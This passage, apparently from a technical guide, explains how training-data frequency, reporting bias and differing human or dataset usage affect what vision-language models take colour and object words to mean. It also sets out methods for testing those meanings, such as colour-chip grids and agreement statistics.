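Each gain of b percentage points therefore takes ten times as many examples as the last. If going from 100 to 1,000 examples adds 8 points, going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds another 8.

Models might do better on frequent concepts simply because their training data contain near-copies of the test pictures. To check this, the researchers used a model trained without the 50 million pairs most similar to the test sets. Its accuracy was lower overall but still rose with frequency. They also collected new pictures of 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake. 40 CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on these pictures than on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. The straight-line relationship between frequency and accuracy comes from averages over groups of concepts, so a single word can lie well above or below the line.

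Users usually combine several words. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP models on pictures and captions that combine objects found separately in the training data but never together. The models had the right picture among their first ten results about as often for these captions as for familiar combinations. Their success could be predicted from the geometric mean of the objects' counts in the training data, which for two objects is √(n₁ · n₂).

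Suppose the training data contain 100 ocarinas and 1,000,000 tables. The geometric mean of the two counts is 10,000. Adding 900 ocarinas would raise it to about 31,600, but the same increase would take 9 million more tables, so the rarer object is the main limit. Wiedemer and colleagues expected colours combined with single objects to behave similarly, but they tested only objects.

Actions seem to be harder to recombine. Guo and Wray (2026), in *Better Retrieval, Not Better Binding*, counted verbs, nouns and their pairings in the narrated videos used to train a video model, EgoVLPv2, and had the model find kitchen videos from descriptions such as "cut onion". It scored 24.3 out of 100 on pairings that occurred in training. On new pairings of familiar words it scored 14.9, no better than the 15.0 it scored when the verb or the noun was missing from the training data. The last two groups were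 small, and their videos may have been harder for other reasons. Still, a tester should count important phrases as well as single words, especially for instructions.

### When the training data are closed

The companies behind many widely used models do not publish their training data, so a tester has to count words in a public collection instead. This works to some extent. Parashar and colleagues found that CLIP and MetaCLIP, whose training data are private, also had trouble with concepts that are rare in LAION. For text, even a plain list of word frequencies can be informative. In *FreqBLiMP* (2026), language models gave lower probabilities to sentences with rarer words, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99, although the frequencies came from an outside source. But a word list does not record how often the thing a word names was visible in the images.

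Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, used word counts from Google Books as a stand-in. They tested two VLMs on 495 short videos of faces, 45 for each of 11 emotion labels, and compared the models' scores for each label with how common the word is in English books. The correlation was 0.79 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.80 for Qwen2.5-VL. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms, Gemini scored 0.60 on happiness, 0.26 on disappointment and 0.09 on helplessness.

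With only 11 labels, a correlation of 0.79 is compatible with a true value between about 0.37 and 0.94. Helplessness may also be harder to see on a face than happiness, however common the word is. The best evidence against that explanation is that Qwen2.5-VL did better on the rare emotions after extra training on equal numbers of videos for each label. This supports a lack of examples as the cause, but does not show that book counts measure it accurately. Agarwal and colleagues call the counts a correlative stand-in, not a causal one.

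The size of the error depends on the stand-in. The correlation for Gemini fell to 0.63 with word counts from Chinese books. Public image collections also differ from one another. Udandarao and colleagues found correlations of 0.63 to 0.76 between the concept counts of LAION-400M and those of three smaller collections. Even 0.76 leaves about 42% of the variation unexplained, and a correlation over a whole list is weak evidence of how its rarest words are ordered. It is safer to use two or three public collections and to test any word that is rare in one of them. Public collections will not show what a company has added privately, such as a paint catalogue full of unusual colour names.

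### What people leave out of captions

Counting captions measures what people write about pictures, which differs from what the pictures show. Someone who posts a photo from a stadium is more likely to write that they are at the game than that 37 people are standing behind a field. Researchers call this reporting bias. Kamath and colleagues looked for four kinds of information that people tend to omit and estimated how often each occurs in LAION-2B, a version of LAION with about 2 billion image-caption pairs.

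| Information | Captions with a keyword | After checking by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Position ("left of") | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Number | 8.8% | 1.7% |
| Negation | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Time ("before", "after") | 0.9% | 0.2% |

By comparison, the single word "black" occurs in 3.2% of the captions and "white" in 3%.

People leave negations and relations in time out of captions by habit, even when they could report them. When people captioned 100 photos with ordinary instructions, two of the captions contained a real negation and two described a relation in time. When the instructions explicitly asked for such information, the numbers rose to 52 and 44 for the same photos.

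Kamath and colleagues left colour words out of their tests because colours are easier to learn. Black shoes and a black horse are visibly the same colour, but the scene before a game looks nothing like the scene before an exam. Reporting bias still affects how many examples a colour word gets. Captions are less likely to mention a banana's colour when it is yellow than when it is green, and a photo of a caramel-coloured sofa may well be captioned "sofa". Such photos don't teach a model the word "caramel", however many a collection contains.

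Words with several senses cause the opposite error, a count that is too high. A search for "tiger" also finds tiger sharks and Tiger Woods. Parashar and colleagues used the language model Llama-2 to compare each caption with a definition and discard those that used the word in a different sense. They adjusted the definitions until, in a small checked sample, more than 85% of the captions the model kept were right, but they could not measure how many good captions it discarded across the whole collection. Overcounting is worse for colour words that also name foods, since nearly all the matches may be irrelevant.

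A word can also have plenty of visible uses and still be hard to learn, if people apply it to different shades.

### Whether more data removes the problem

The formula above suggests that larger collections are not enough, even though accuracy rises with the number of examples. Making a collection ten times larger, with the same mix of words, adds b points to the accuracy for every word. Rare words therefore stay just as far behind common ones until the common ones approach 100%.

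Parashar and colleagues compared two versions of the same small CLIP model, one trained on LAION-400M and the other on the larger LAION-2B. With the larger dataset, accuracy rose from 55.2% to 61.0% on the least frequent fifth of ImageNet's classes and from 64.8% to 68.0% on the rest, so the gap shrank from 9.6 to 7.0 percentage points. Algayres and colleagues found that language models trained on 100 million words handled rare words better than models trained on 10 million, even when the words had occurred equally often in both training sets. More text apparently helps a model learn more from each example.

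The balance of the data matters as well as the amount. In *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-Training*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) grouped similar training pictures and drew from each group in proportion to its size raised to the power 0.2. A group 1,000 times larger than another supplied only about four times as many pictures. This raised accuracy on the 290 rare concepts of Udandarao and colleagues from 36.2% with ordinary random sampling to 46.5%, and ImageNet accuracy from 66.2% to 69.2%. Both models processed the same number of pictures, so the improvement did not come from more training.

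More data helps much less with information that people usually leave out. Kamath and colleagues tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, trained on 80 million to 2 billion image-text pairs. Larger models and more data brought no improvement on position or time and very little on negation. Counting improved, but so slowly that reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computation.

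Some newer models did far better on position. The OpenCLIP models in the main comparison scored 26% to 31%, with 25% expected by chance, while GPT-4o scored 91.5% and Qwen2-VL scored 98.3%. Size is unlikely to explain the improvement, because Qwen2-VL has only 7 billion parameters. The newer models were more likely trained on data chosen to include information about position, although the companies have not published enough to confirm this. GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL date from 2024, and current models are probably better.

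The objection is therefore partly right. Larger collections should help with an unusual colour or object if people name it in captions, but not much if they usually leave it out.

### Low accuracy and wrong meanings

A model can score low on a rare word without having a stable wrong meaning for it. Its errors may be scattered over several colours, or may all come from a default answer it gives for unfamiliar words.

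The emotion study shows how hard it is to tell whether a model has learned a wrong meaning or is using a default label. The VLMs often labelled disappointment as sadness but almost never the reverse, so they may have learned that "disappointment" means sadness. Agarwal and colleagues concluded instead that the models fall back on common labels when they are unsure, and for other rare emotions the errors were scattered. Deciding between these explanations requires tests that vary the word and the scene separately.

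Frequent words can also be at risk. Guo and Wray also measured how strongly their video model preferred the right description to one with a different noun, such as "cut tomato" for "cut onion", or a different verb, such as "wash onion". The preference for the right noun was stronger for pairings that had occurred more often in training (a correlation of 0.18), but the preference for the right verb was slightly weaker (−0.07), even though the model found the videos of frequent pairings more easily. A high count for "cut onion" is therefore a poor guide to how well the model distinguishes cutting from washing.

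## Checking whether people and datasets use the word alike

Before calling a model's reading of a word wrong, a tester has to find out whether people agree on the right one. Suppose the tester has found 2,400 captions that use "caramel" for a colour in the picture. If half of the writers meant a golden yellow and the other half a light brown, the model has plenty of examples but no single meaning to learn.

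Usage can vary between speakers, regions, languages, and datasets. Two speakers of the same language may draw the line between caramel and yellow at different shades, and a whole region or language may draw it somewhere else. A dataset may also have a written labeling rule, and labels that follow it can still look wrong to an ordinary speaker.

### Differences between speakers

In *Not All Color Categories Are Equally Stable*, Toganas, Yerkin and colleagues (2026) asked 92 people at a university in Kazakhstan to name 18 colour samples in their own words, in Kazakh, Russian or English. The samples came from a colour model that classes six of them as red, six as yellow and six as green. Words for green made up 66% of the answers for the green samples, words for red made up 46% for the red samples, and words for yellow made up only 39% for the yellow samples. The yellow samples were also called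 brown (9% of answers), mustard and beige (about 7% each).

People probably disagreed less than the 39% average suggests. "Yellow" made up 94% of the answers for a light, strongly saturated yellow but 4% for a darker sample of medium saturation, where most people may have agreed on another name. The average therefore also depends on how broadly the colour model defines yellow. Still, caramel belongs among the darker yellows and light browns, for which the participants used many different names. One participant described a sample as "between brown and yellow", which the researchers counted as unknown, along with "camel".

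People who give the same thing different names may still agree on what those names mean. Gualdoni and Boleda (2024), in *Why do objects have many names?*, analysed the colour-description game from *Colors in Context*. English speakers chose more specific words for the same colour when the closest alternative was more similar to it. For example, a speaker might call a colour "purple" when the alternatives were green, but "magenta" when one of them was another purple. The Mandarin data showed no such effect, but there were only 29 colours to compare. Someone who calls a block "brown" may be just as willing to call it "caramel". Asking people to name a colour shows which word they think of first, so to find a word's extension, a tester has to ask whether the word applies.

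The same caution applies to object names. The ManyNames dataset contains 36 English answers for each of 25,000 objects in photographs. He, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Familiarity on Naming Variation*, added a Mandarin version with an average of 20 names for each of 1,319 images. They measured variation by entropy:

H = Σ_i p_i log₂(1/p_i)

where p_i is the share of people who gave name i. H is 0 if everyone gives the same name and 1 if two names are equally common. For one picture of a dog, 21 of 23 people said "dog", so H was 0.5. For a picture of a woman it was 1.8. Twelve of 19 people said "woman", and the others chose words such as "lady", "person" and "tourist". The average over all images was 1.9, ranging from 1.2 for animals and plants to 2.3 for buildings.

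All the names for the woman could be correct. The names for a polar bear had about the same entropy, 2.0, but included the mistakes "dog" and "seahorse". Entropy does not distinguish a rich vocabulary from confusion. He and colleagues therefore removed answers that named something else in the picture, such as the wearer instead of the shirt, though a few remained. They also found that familiarity both reduces variation, because people tend to settle on one name for familiar things, and increases it, because people have more words for things they often talk about. How common a thing is therefore does not show how much its names will vary.

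Some of the variation could be carelessness. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) measured this by asking 1,799 people questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin, and asking each question twice. People repeated their own answer 88% of the time, while the reported agreement between people was 50%. The researchers then grouped people who answered alike, using a statistical method that favours few groups unless the answers clearly support more. They estimated that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning. Participants expected others to agree with them more often than others actually did, so testers should not rely on their own sense of what "caramel" means.

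The 88% and the 50% are not directly comparable. When a question has only two possible answers, random pairs from a large group agree about half the time or more. The reported agreement was as low as 33% for some words, so it must measure something stricter than how often pairs agree. The questions were also about similarity, and two people can disagree about whether a finch resembles a penguin but still call exactly the same birds finches.

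People can also understand each other when a word covers a wide range of shades. *An Annotated Corpus of Reference Resolution for Interpreting Common Grounding* (Udagawa and Aizawa, 2019) studied a game in which two players each saw seven grey dots and had to agree on one that both could see. The adjectives players used for the dots, including "black", covered wide and overlapping ranges of grey. Even so, people were slightly more likely to pick exactly the same dots for phrases with "black" than for other phrases. If one dot is dark grey and the other six are pale, it is obvious which one is "black", even to people who would disagree about other shades or to a model that has learned the wrong meaning.

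### Differences between regions and languages

In American English, a biscuit is a kind of soft bread, while in British English it is what Americans call a cookie. A model trained mostly on American captions could bring a British user the wrong food even though it had learned its data correctly. Dialect words can cause similar errors in image generators.

Translation does not remove the problem. *Shared structure of fundamental human experience revealed by polysemy network* notes that languages differ considerably in which meanings one word covers. A small example comes from the naming experiment in Kazakhstan, where about 12% of the answers to the green samples were words such as the Russian *salatovy*, a light green named after salad. The researchers counted these words separately from green. Including them would have raised the share for green from 66% to 77%.

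A tester should therefore recruit people from where the model will be used, though this may be difficult. He and colleagues found their Mandarin speakers mainly through an online platform used mostly in Europe and the United States, so the names may not fully reflect usage in China.

### When a dataset has its own rule

The makers of a dataset can define a word to suit their purpose. *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?* (2026) gives the example of "tie", which usually means a necktie in COCO and Objects365, two large image collections. Some definitions are much more detailed. Under the instructions in *Beyond Saying Less* (2026), the label "book" applies to a visible spine but not to an e-reader that shows a page.

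The most thorough study of such a mismatch is *Revisiting Few-Shot Object Detection with Vision-Language Models* (Madan, Peri and colleagues, 2023, revised 2024). It uses nuImages, a dataset of street scenes for self-driving cars. The nuImages labeling rules separate a truck's cab from its trailer and include the rider in the box around a bicycle. Open-vocabulary detectors learned these words mostly from the web, where "truck" means the whole vehicle and "bicycle" does not include the rider.

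A detector can find every truck and still fail this test. Suppose the correct box covers only the cab, which takes up a third of the vehicle's area in the picture. If the detector draws a box around the whole vehicle, the overlap, which is the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover, is only a third. Scoring usually requires at least a half, so the box counts as a false detection and the truck counts as missed, although most people would say that the detector found it.

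Madan and colleagues compared ways to adapt detectors to the 18 nuImages classes, mostly with ten labelled examples per class. They scored the detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects, draws more accurate boxes and raises fewer false alarms.

| Method | Detector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Class names only | Detic | 14.4 |
| Class names only | GLIP | 17.0 |
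| Class names and synonyms | Detic | 14.9 |
| Class names and synonyms | GLIP | 17.2 |
| Ordinary further training | Detic | 16.1 |
| Further training that allows for missing labels | Detic | 17.2 |
| Adjusting only the vectors of the class names | GLIP | 19.4 |
| Example pictures only | MQ-GLIP | 14.1 |
| Class names and example pictures | MQ-GLIP | 21.4 |
| The same, with descriptions written by GPT-4o | MQ-GLIP | 22.0 |
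| Winner of a 2024 competition | not disclosed | 45.4 |

Synonyms hardly helped, which is unsurprising for trucks, since "lorry" also means the whole vehicle. Adding example pictures to the names worked better, probably because a picture can show where the box should end. A separate problem is that pictures chosen as examples of motorcycles may have no labels for the cars in the background, so ordinary training treats those cars as examples of things that are not cars. Accounting for the missing labels raised Detic's score by about one point.

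The choice of examples also mattered. Detic scored 13.1 on strollers with five random examples per class, and 18.5 with the set of five that worked best on separate pictures. The best examples were large, clear and mostly unobstructed.

These scores are averages over all 18 classes, some of which, such as debris, are difficult for other reasons, so they do not show how well any detector learned the rules for trucks and bicycles. The competition winner's score shows that much better results were possible, but the team did not reveal its method.

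Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues (2025) collected 100 datasets with 564 classes in a larger follow-up, *Roboflow100-VL*. They looked for class names that are ambiguous on their own, such as "button", which can be part of a shirt or a device. The detector GroundingDINO scored 15.7 when given only the class names and 33.3 after training on ten examples per class. In a competition on 20 of the datasets, the winning team scored 50.1.

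Written instructions often failed to help. Robicheaux and colleagues gave general-purpose models a description of each class, which GPT-4o had drafted and people had checked. On the 20 competition datasets, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 15.5 with class names to 6.8 with the instructions, while Qwen2.5-VL's rose from 5.0 to 7.2. *DetPO* (Gare, Peri and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the same datasets. Gemini 3 Pro scored 21.9 with names, 23.0 with instructions added and 23.9 with example pictures as well. The smaller Qwen3-VL, with 8 billion parameters, scored 10.4, 11.4 and 7.0 in the same three conditions. Some models can evidently use a definition, but a tester cannot assume that a given model will.

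Gare and colleagues gained more from the examples by using them to rewrite the definition. Their method has the model detect objects in the example pictures, then widens the definition to include objects the model missed and narrows it to exclude false detections. In one case, this removed "black jersey" from the definition of a volleyball action and added that the player must be jumping. Together with a step that rechecks each box, the method raised a larger Qwen3-VL's score from 11.9 to 21.6 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 23.8 to 26.4.

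### How pooling creates a wrong meaning

Developers often combine datasets to get more examples. If the datasets use a word differently, a model trained on the combined data can learn a meaning that is wrong for its users. The following numbers are invented to show how this happens. Suppose "caramel" occurs in captions for pet photos and for furniture photos, and each use refers to either a yellowish or a brownish shade.

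| Source | Uses that are yellowish | Share of training uses | Share of users' requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet photos | 70% | 80% | 5% |
| Furniture | 5% | 20% | 95% |

The yellowish reading is right for 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.57, or 57%, of the training uses, so a model that has to settle on one shade will do best in training by choosing yellowish. The same reading is right for only 0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0825, or about 8%, of users' requests, even though neither source contains any labelling mistakes.

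The result depends on the mix of sources, not the amount of data. With these numbers, yellowish is the majority meaning whenever pet photos supply more than about 69% of the training uses. Giving the two sources equal weight would reduce its share to 37.5%, and brownish would then be the better choice for the model. Equal weights help here only because most users want furniture.

The model could also learn both meanings and choose between them by context. If it took "caramel" to mean yellowish for pets and brownish for furniture, it would be right for 75% of the training uses and 94% of the requests. This works only when the scene provides that context. Two blocks on a table are neither pets nor furniture, so a robot would have no basis for choosing a meaning.

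Object datasets have similar conflicts. *Bridging Annotation Gaps* (Kennerley, Schönlieb and colleagues, 2025) compares three collections of street scenes. Waymo and nuImages both draw one box around a cyclist and the bicycle, but they assign that box to different classes from each other. Cityscapes labels the cyclist and the bicycle separately. Waymo's class "vehicle" covers five classes in Cityscapes and nine in nuImages. The researchers kept each dataset's classes separate, even when the names matched, so that training would not merge different meanings.

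They then translated the labels to fit the rules of the target dataset, the one the detector was meant for. They trained one detector on each dataset and used it to label the pictures in the others. Another model combined these guesses with the original human labels. With 3,000 pictures from each dataset, training on the translated labels raised average precision from 55.2 to 59.6 on Cityscapes, from 39.2 to 41.5 on nuImages and from 44.6 to 47.9 on Waymo, compared with training on the target dataset alone. A second dataset with different rules can therefore still help, as long as the developer knows about the differences.

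### How to check for agreement

If a dataset's labelling rules are available, the tester should read them first. Few dataset creators publish their rules, according to Robicheaux and colleagues, and web captions have none, so the tester usually has to look at how people used the word.

Each source should have its own sample, for example 50 uses from pet photos, 50 from furniture and 50 from users' requests. In a random sample of 50 from the pooled data, only about ten would come from furniture. If the true share in one source is 70%, a sample of 50 uses from that source will usually give a figure between 57% and 83%, which is precise enough to distinguish it from 5%.

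At least three people then mark the object that each use of the word refers to. They need the options "several objects fit" and "cannot tell". Udagawa and Aizawa offered both options, and their annotators used them in 4.7% and 0.8% of judgements, respectively. The tester can record the colour of each marked object, preferably by having people match it to a colour chart, because lighting changes the colour values in a photo.

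If a picture contains both a yellow and a brown candidate, the people marking it will use their own meaning of "caramel". It therefore helps to run a second task in which people from each user group see the same colour samples and say whether each is caramel. Repeating some samples, as Marti and colleagues did with their questions, shows how much of the disagreement comes from individuals answering inconsistently.

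Raw agreement can look high when most of the answers are "no". Measures such as Cohen's kappa correct for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement and P_e the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two people each call 10 of 100 samples caramel. By chance, they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of the samples. If they agree on 90%, κ is only 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. For the grey dots, pairs of annotators agreed 96.3% of the time on whether a given dot belonged to the referent. A similar correction lowers that figure to 88.7%.

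The κ score depends on how the tester estimates chance agreement. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) reports 86% raw agreement and a κ of 0.72, with chance agreement set at 50%. If chance agreement had been set at 70%, the same 86% would have given a κ of 0.53.

It is best to decide in advance how much agreement is enough. *Attribution Gaps in Zero-Training LLM+OVOD Pipelines* (2026) set a minimum κ of 0.6 for sorting labels into synonyms, more specific terms and names of different objects. Its main judge, a language model, reached only 0.51 against a person's labels, so the paper did not report the three-way split. When synonyms and more specific terms were merged, its three judges reached 0.65 to 0.80. This simpler split is weaker evidence because it was chosen after the results were seen. Merging categories could also work for colours if the tester plans it beforehand, since people may agree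 that a block is not caramel even when they disagree about its exact shade.

The tester then compares agreement within each source with agreement between sources. In the constructed example, two random uses of "caramel" from furniture fall on the same side of the yellowish–brownish line 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). The figure is 58% for two uses from pet photos and only 32% for one use from each source. "Caramel" thus has a fairly settled meaning for furniture and a different, much looser one for pets.

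| Agreement within sources | Agreement between sources | What to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The word has one meaning, and a model can learn it from the pooled data |
| High | Low | Each source has its own meaning, so keep them apart and choose the one the users share |
| Low | Low | The data contain no settled meaning, so do not score the model against a single answer |

Low agreement within a source may also come from two groups of speakers who each use the word consistently. To check this, the tester needs many answers from each person to group people who answer similarly. Marti and colleagues found distinct groups among only 50 people. If the groups match something the developer knows about the users, such as their region, the model may be able to use the right meaning for each group.

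### When the model's reading is a minority usage

Suppose one person in five calls the yellow block caramel. A model that does the same may have learned a less common but legitimate usage. To find out, the tester should compare the model's answers with people's answers over a whole set of colour samples. People who call yellow caramel may use the word broadly and apply it to light brown too. In that case, a model that accepts yellow but rejects light brown agrees with them on one sample but uses the word differently. If nobody's answers resemble the model's over the whole set, its answer for yellow can't be justified as minority usage.

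A legitimate reading can still be wrong for the task. A detector that puts a box around the whole truck matches how most people use the word. This is an error only for someone who needs the nuImages rule, but for that person it is as serious as any other error, and adapting the detector is the right response. Similarly, a furniture shop whose customers almost all use "caramel" to mean brown should correct a model that treats it as yellowish, even if pet owners use the word in the yellowish sense.

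Without such a purpose, a test can accept more than one answer. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) introduced a model that outlines everything in a picture that matches a short phrase. Some phrases have more than one reasonable reading, such as "mirror", which may or may not include the frame. The researchers therefore had three experts annotate the test pictures and designed the scoring to allow for several valid readings.

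Such scoring can become too lenient. If 20% of people accept a reading, the chance that at least one of three annotators does is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, so a test that accepts any annotator's reading would pass this one about half the time. With a larger panel, the tester can instead report the share of people who accept each of the model's answers, so that a reading shared by 20% does not get the same credit as one shared by 90%.

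## Testing what a model takes a colour word to mean

If people agree well enough on "caramel", the tester can compare their use of the word with the model's. A grid of colour chips covers the whole range of shades, so it shows where the model's use of the word begins and ends, while a scene with two blocks shows only which block the model picks.

### The colour-chip test

The tester chooses a set of colour chips, for example the 330 standard ones used to compare colour words across languages, and adds extra shades around caramel. The tester then shows an image-question model one chip at a time and asks, "Is this colour caramel?" The chips appear in random order, and each appears several times because the same model can answer differently on different runs. The set also includes blues and greens, to detect a model that answers yes to everything.

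A contrastive model gives each chip a score instead of a yes or no, so the tester has to decide which chips count as "caramel". One rule takes as many of the top-scoring chips as people chose. Because this fixes the number of chips, it can show that a meaning has shifted, but not that it is too wide or too narrow. Another rule counts a chip only if "caramel" scores higher on it than every other colour word on a list. This lets the number of chips vary, but it may exclude chips that people would also call caramel because a common word such as "brown" scores higher on them.

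People answer the same yes-or-no question about the same chips, and a chip is in their set if at least half of them say yes. Precision is the share of chips in the model's set that are also in the people's set, and recall is the share of chips in the people's set that are also in the model's.

Suppose people call 20 chips caramel and the model picks 25, including 5 of those 20. Precision is 5/25, or 0.20, and recall is 5/20, or 0.25. Both are low, but the model's 20 wrong chips are more informative than these scores, because people call 15 of them yellow. If people call 60 of the grid's 480 chips yellow, 20 mistakes drawn at random from the 460 chips that people don't call caramel would include fewer than three yellow chips on average (20 × 60/460). The model's meaning has evidently shifted toward yellow.

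Other faults leave different patterns, as these invented results show.

| Model's meaning of "caramel" | Chips picked | Shared with people | Precision | Recall | Wrong chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted toward yellow | 25 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 15 of 20 are yellow |
| Too wide | 60 | 20 | 0.33 | 1.00 | All around caramel |
| Too narrow | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | None |
| None (random picks) | 25 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.05 | Scattered |

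The test is also worth running with "yellow" and with a nonsense word such as "glimborp". If the model picks nearly the same 25 chips for "yellow" as for the word being tested, it treats the two as synonyms, like the child who chose olive for both "chromium" and "green". If it also picks them for "glimborp", they are its default choice.

Precision depends on the grid as well as on the model. If the grid had twice as many yellow chips, the same model would pick about 30 of them instead of 15, and its precision would fall from 0.20 to 0.125 even though the meaning it gave the word had not changed. Results from different grids are therefore not comparable.

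### Naming the same chips

Next, the tester asks the model to name each chip in its own words. If it calls the caramel chips "light brown" and the yellow chips "yellow", it can tell the colours apart, so the fault is in its meaning for "caramel".

If a model calls two different groups of colour samples "yellow", it may not distinguish them visually, or it may just use few colour words. In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (September 2025), GLM4.1V called a wide range of blues just "blue", while Qwen2.5 divided them into "light blue", "blue" and "dark blue". Having the model match samples without colour names can show which explanation is right.

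That study tested six VLMs with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one experiment, the VLMs named each of the 330 standard chips with a single word. The paper's summary gives an accuracy of 94% to 98% on the 111 most typical colours, which people agree on most, but the range in its table is 83% (Qwen2.5) to 100% (GLM4.1V). On all 330 chips, the range in the table is 64% to 83%. The study scored the full set against two computer models of human colour naming, so errors in those computer models may explain some of the drop. Still, the lower figures are the better guide for a shade like caramel, which lies between the typical browns, oranges and yellows.

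In the main experiment, the models freely named each of 957 colour samples 100 times. All the models shared 21 terms, which made up 67.7% of the answers. These include "brown", "tan", "beige", "orange" and "yellow" but not "caramel". Naming can't replace the yes-or-no question, because a model that never uses the word "caramel" may still answer correctly when asked whether a sample is caramel.

The repetitions also showed that some models give unstable answers. GLM4.1V had 24 colour names that it gave to at least one sample in all 100 runs, while Qwen2.5 and another model, JanusPro, had only two each. A tester who asks Qwen2.5 or JanusPro only once may record an answer that would change on the next run.

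The results also depend on the language of the question. The models shared 22 terms in Chinese but only six in French, Japanese or Korean. One model that is weak in a language can lower the shared count for that language, so these counts don't measure what each model can do. Even so, testing only in English is not enough for a product with French users.

A contrastive model can't name a colour chip freely, but a tester can examine the vectors it computes for the chips. *Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) compared the distances between such vectors from 11 image encoders with a model of human colour categories. That human model, based on a survey of 2,496 people, allows a shade to belong partly to yellow and partly to brown. For a small version of CLIP, the correlation was 0.40 with flat patches and 0.56 with shaded spheres of the same colours. Four of the five encoders trained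 with text had higher correlations with spheres. An encoder trained to fill in missing parts of pictures had a correlation of about 0.66 with either. Tests with flat chips can thus underestimate how well a CLIP-like model separates colours, so it makes sense to repeat them with spheres before concluding that the model can't distinguish two colours.

### What 162 contrastive models chose

The largest comparison of this kind is the Hues and Cues study of August 2026, by Alabau-Bosque and colleagues. It is named after a board game with 480 colours in 16 rows and 30 columns. The researchers collected answers from 325 people and excluded nine who reported a colour vision deficiency. Each person saw 15 of the 100 words and chose one colour for each, so every word received at least 20 answers. Most participants were young and spoke Spanish.

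For each word, the researchers drew an ellipse around people's answers, wide enough to hold about 95% of them. They counted a model's top-ranked colour as an error if it fell outside the ellipse. They scored each person's answer the same way against everyone else's. The table compares people with the most and least accurate of six model families.

| Kind of word | People | Best family | Worst family |
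|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 11% | 11% | 25% |
| Animals | 16% | 9% | 31% |
| Plants | 13% | 5% | 16% |
| Minerals | 15% | 4% | 20% |
| Environment | 16% | 18% | 34% |
| Feelings, seasons and ideas | 19% | 13% | 31% |
| Popular culture | 20% | 19% | 41% |

Some model families did better than people, but this does not mean that they understood the words better. A model that always chose the average human answer would have no error on this measure, while individual people's answers vary around that average.

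A stricter test compared the centre of each model's top five colours with the centre of people's answers. The two centres differed significantly for 21% to 71% of words, depending on the family and the kind of word. The test does not measure how large the difference is.

Both tests also leave out lightness, because the researchers placed the colours on a diagram that shows only hue and saturation. A dark brown and a bright orange can fall on the same point. To test a word like "caramel", whose colour differs from similar ones partly in lightness, a tester needs a colour space that includes lightness, such as CIELAB.

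Alabau-Bosque and colleagues describe two kinds of serious error. In one, the models chose the wrong colour category, such as green for "wheat" and "sand". In the other, they defaulted to a single greyish-blue cell, as they did for "apple", "toad" and "rage".

Only a wrong category can be a plausible but wrong meaning. Green is wrong for the ripe wheat people had in mind, but wheat fields are green for much of their growth, so the answer could reflect real photographs. Similarly, people chose a brown for "kiwi" and the models chose a green, presumably because people thought of the skin and the models' training pictures mostly showed the flesh. The greyish blue has no such connection to apples. Many of the models also gave it as a default for nonsense words, which suggests that they had no usable colour for "apple". More examples of apples might help them learn one, but correcting a wrong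 meaning requires examples that contradict it.

The default was the models' most frequent choice for 24 of the 100 words, 18 of which came from popular culture or named feelings, seasons and ideas. For eight of the 24, including "whale" and "sadness", people also chose a blue, so the default looked right. It may also have counted as correct for words that people connect with other colours, because it is nearly grey and lies close to the middle of the diagram. Where people's answers scatter widely, the ellipse around them can include the middle.

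However, these lists combine all 162 models, and the most frequent cell for a word may be one that only a minority of models chose. If 30 models defaulted to the same cell for "apple" and the other 132 spread their answers over 40 shades of red, the default would top the list even though four in five models had chosen red. The lists help find suspicious words, but the tester then has to check the answers of the model in use.

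The category labels can also mislead about how close two choices are. For "salmon", people most often chose a cell in the red region and the models chose one in the pink region, but the two cells are only two rows and one column apart. For "ecology", both choices were green but six columns apart. A tester should report the distance between the cells along with their categories.

### The effect of curated training data

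Alabau-Bosque and colleagues also grouped the models by training data. Models trained on carefully filtered datasets, such as DataComp, had lower and more uniform error rates than those trained on larger but less filtered ones, such as LAION. The advantage was clearest for food, animals and plants. For popular culture and abstract ideas, results varied widely regardless of the training data.

The researchers conclude that curation matters more than size, but their comparison can't separate the effects of either from those of other differences between the models. All ten models in the accurate MobileCLIP family were trained on filtered collections, so their accuracy could come from their design instead. The group with the highest errors contained only three models. Judging by the names of their training sets, these models learned from 12 to 15 million pictures, far fewer than LAION's hundreds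 of millions or more, so they may have done badly because they had too little data.

Filtering did not reliably prevent colour defaults either. The study tested two versions of one large model, a CLIPA version of ViT-H, each trained on a different dataset. The version trained on DataComp mostly chose purple for nonsense words, while the version trained on LAION mostly chose the greyish cell, which is easier to recognise as a default.

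### Producing and finding a named colour

Users may want a model to do something with a colour word, such as recolour a design or find an object. *ColorRef* (Loyola, Hoyos-Idrobo and colleagues, 2026) tested recolouring with two language models that received only text. Qwen3-14B read 1,000 colour names from a website where people name colours, and wrote a colour code for each. Its first guess was on average 42.3 units from the recorded colour in CIELAB. The average error was still 36.4 for names that contain an ordinary colour word, such as "dark lavender shoot". With the colour codes used earlier, caramel is about 28 units from brown and 60 from yellow, so an error of that size could easily turn caramel into brown.

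The website records one colour per name, so part of the error may come from people disagreeing about which colour a name means. Loyola and colleagues had no human score to compare with.

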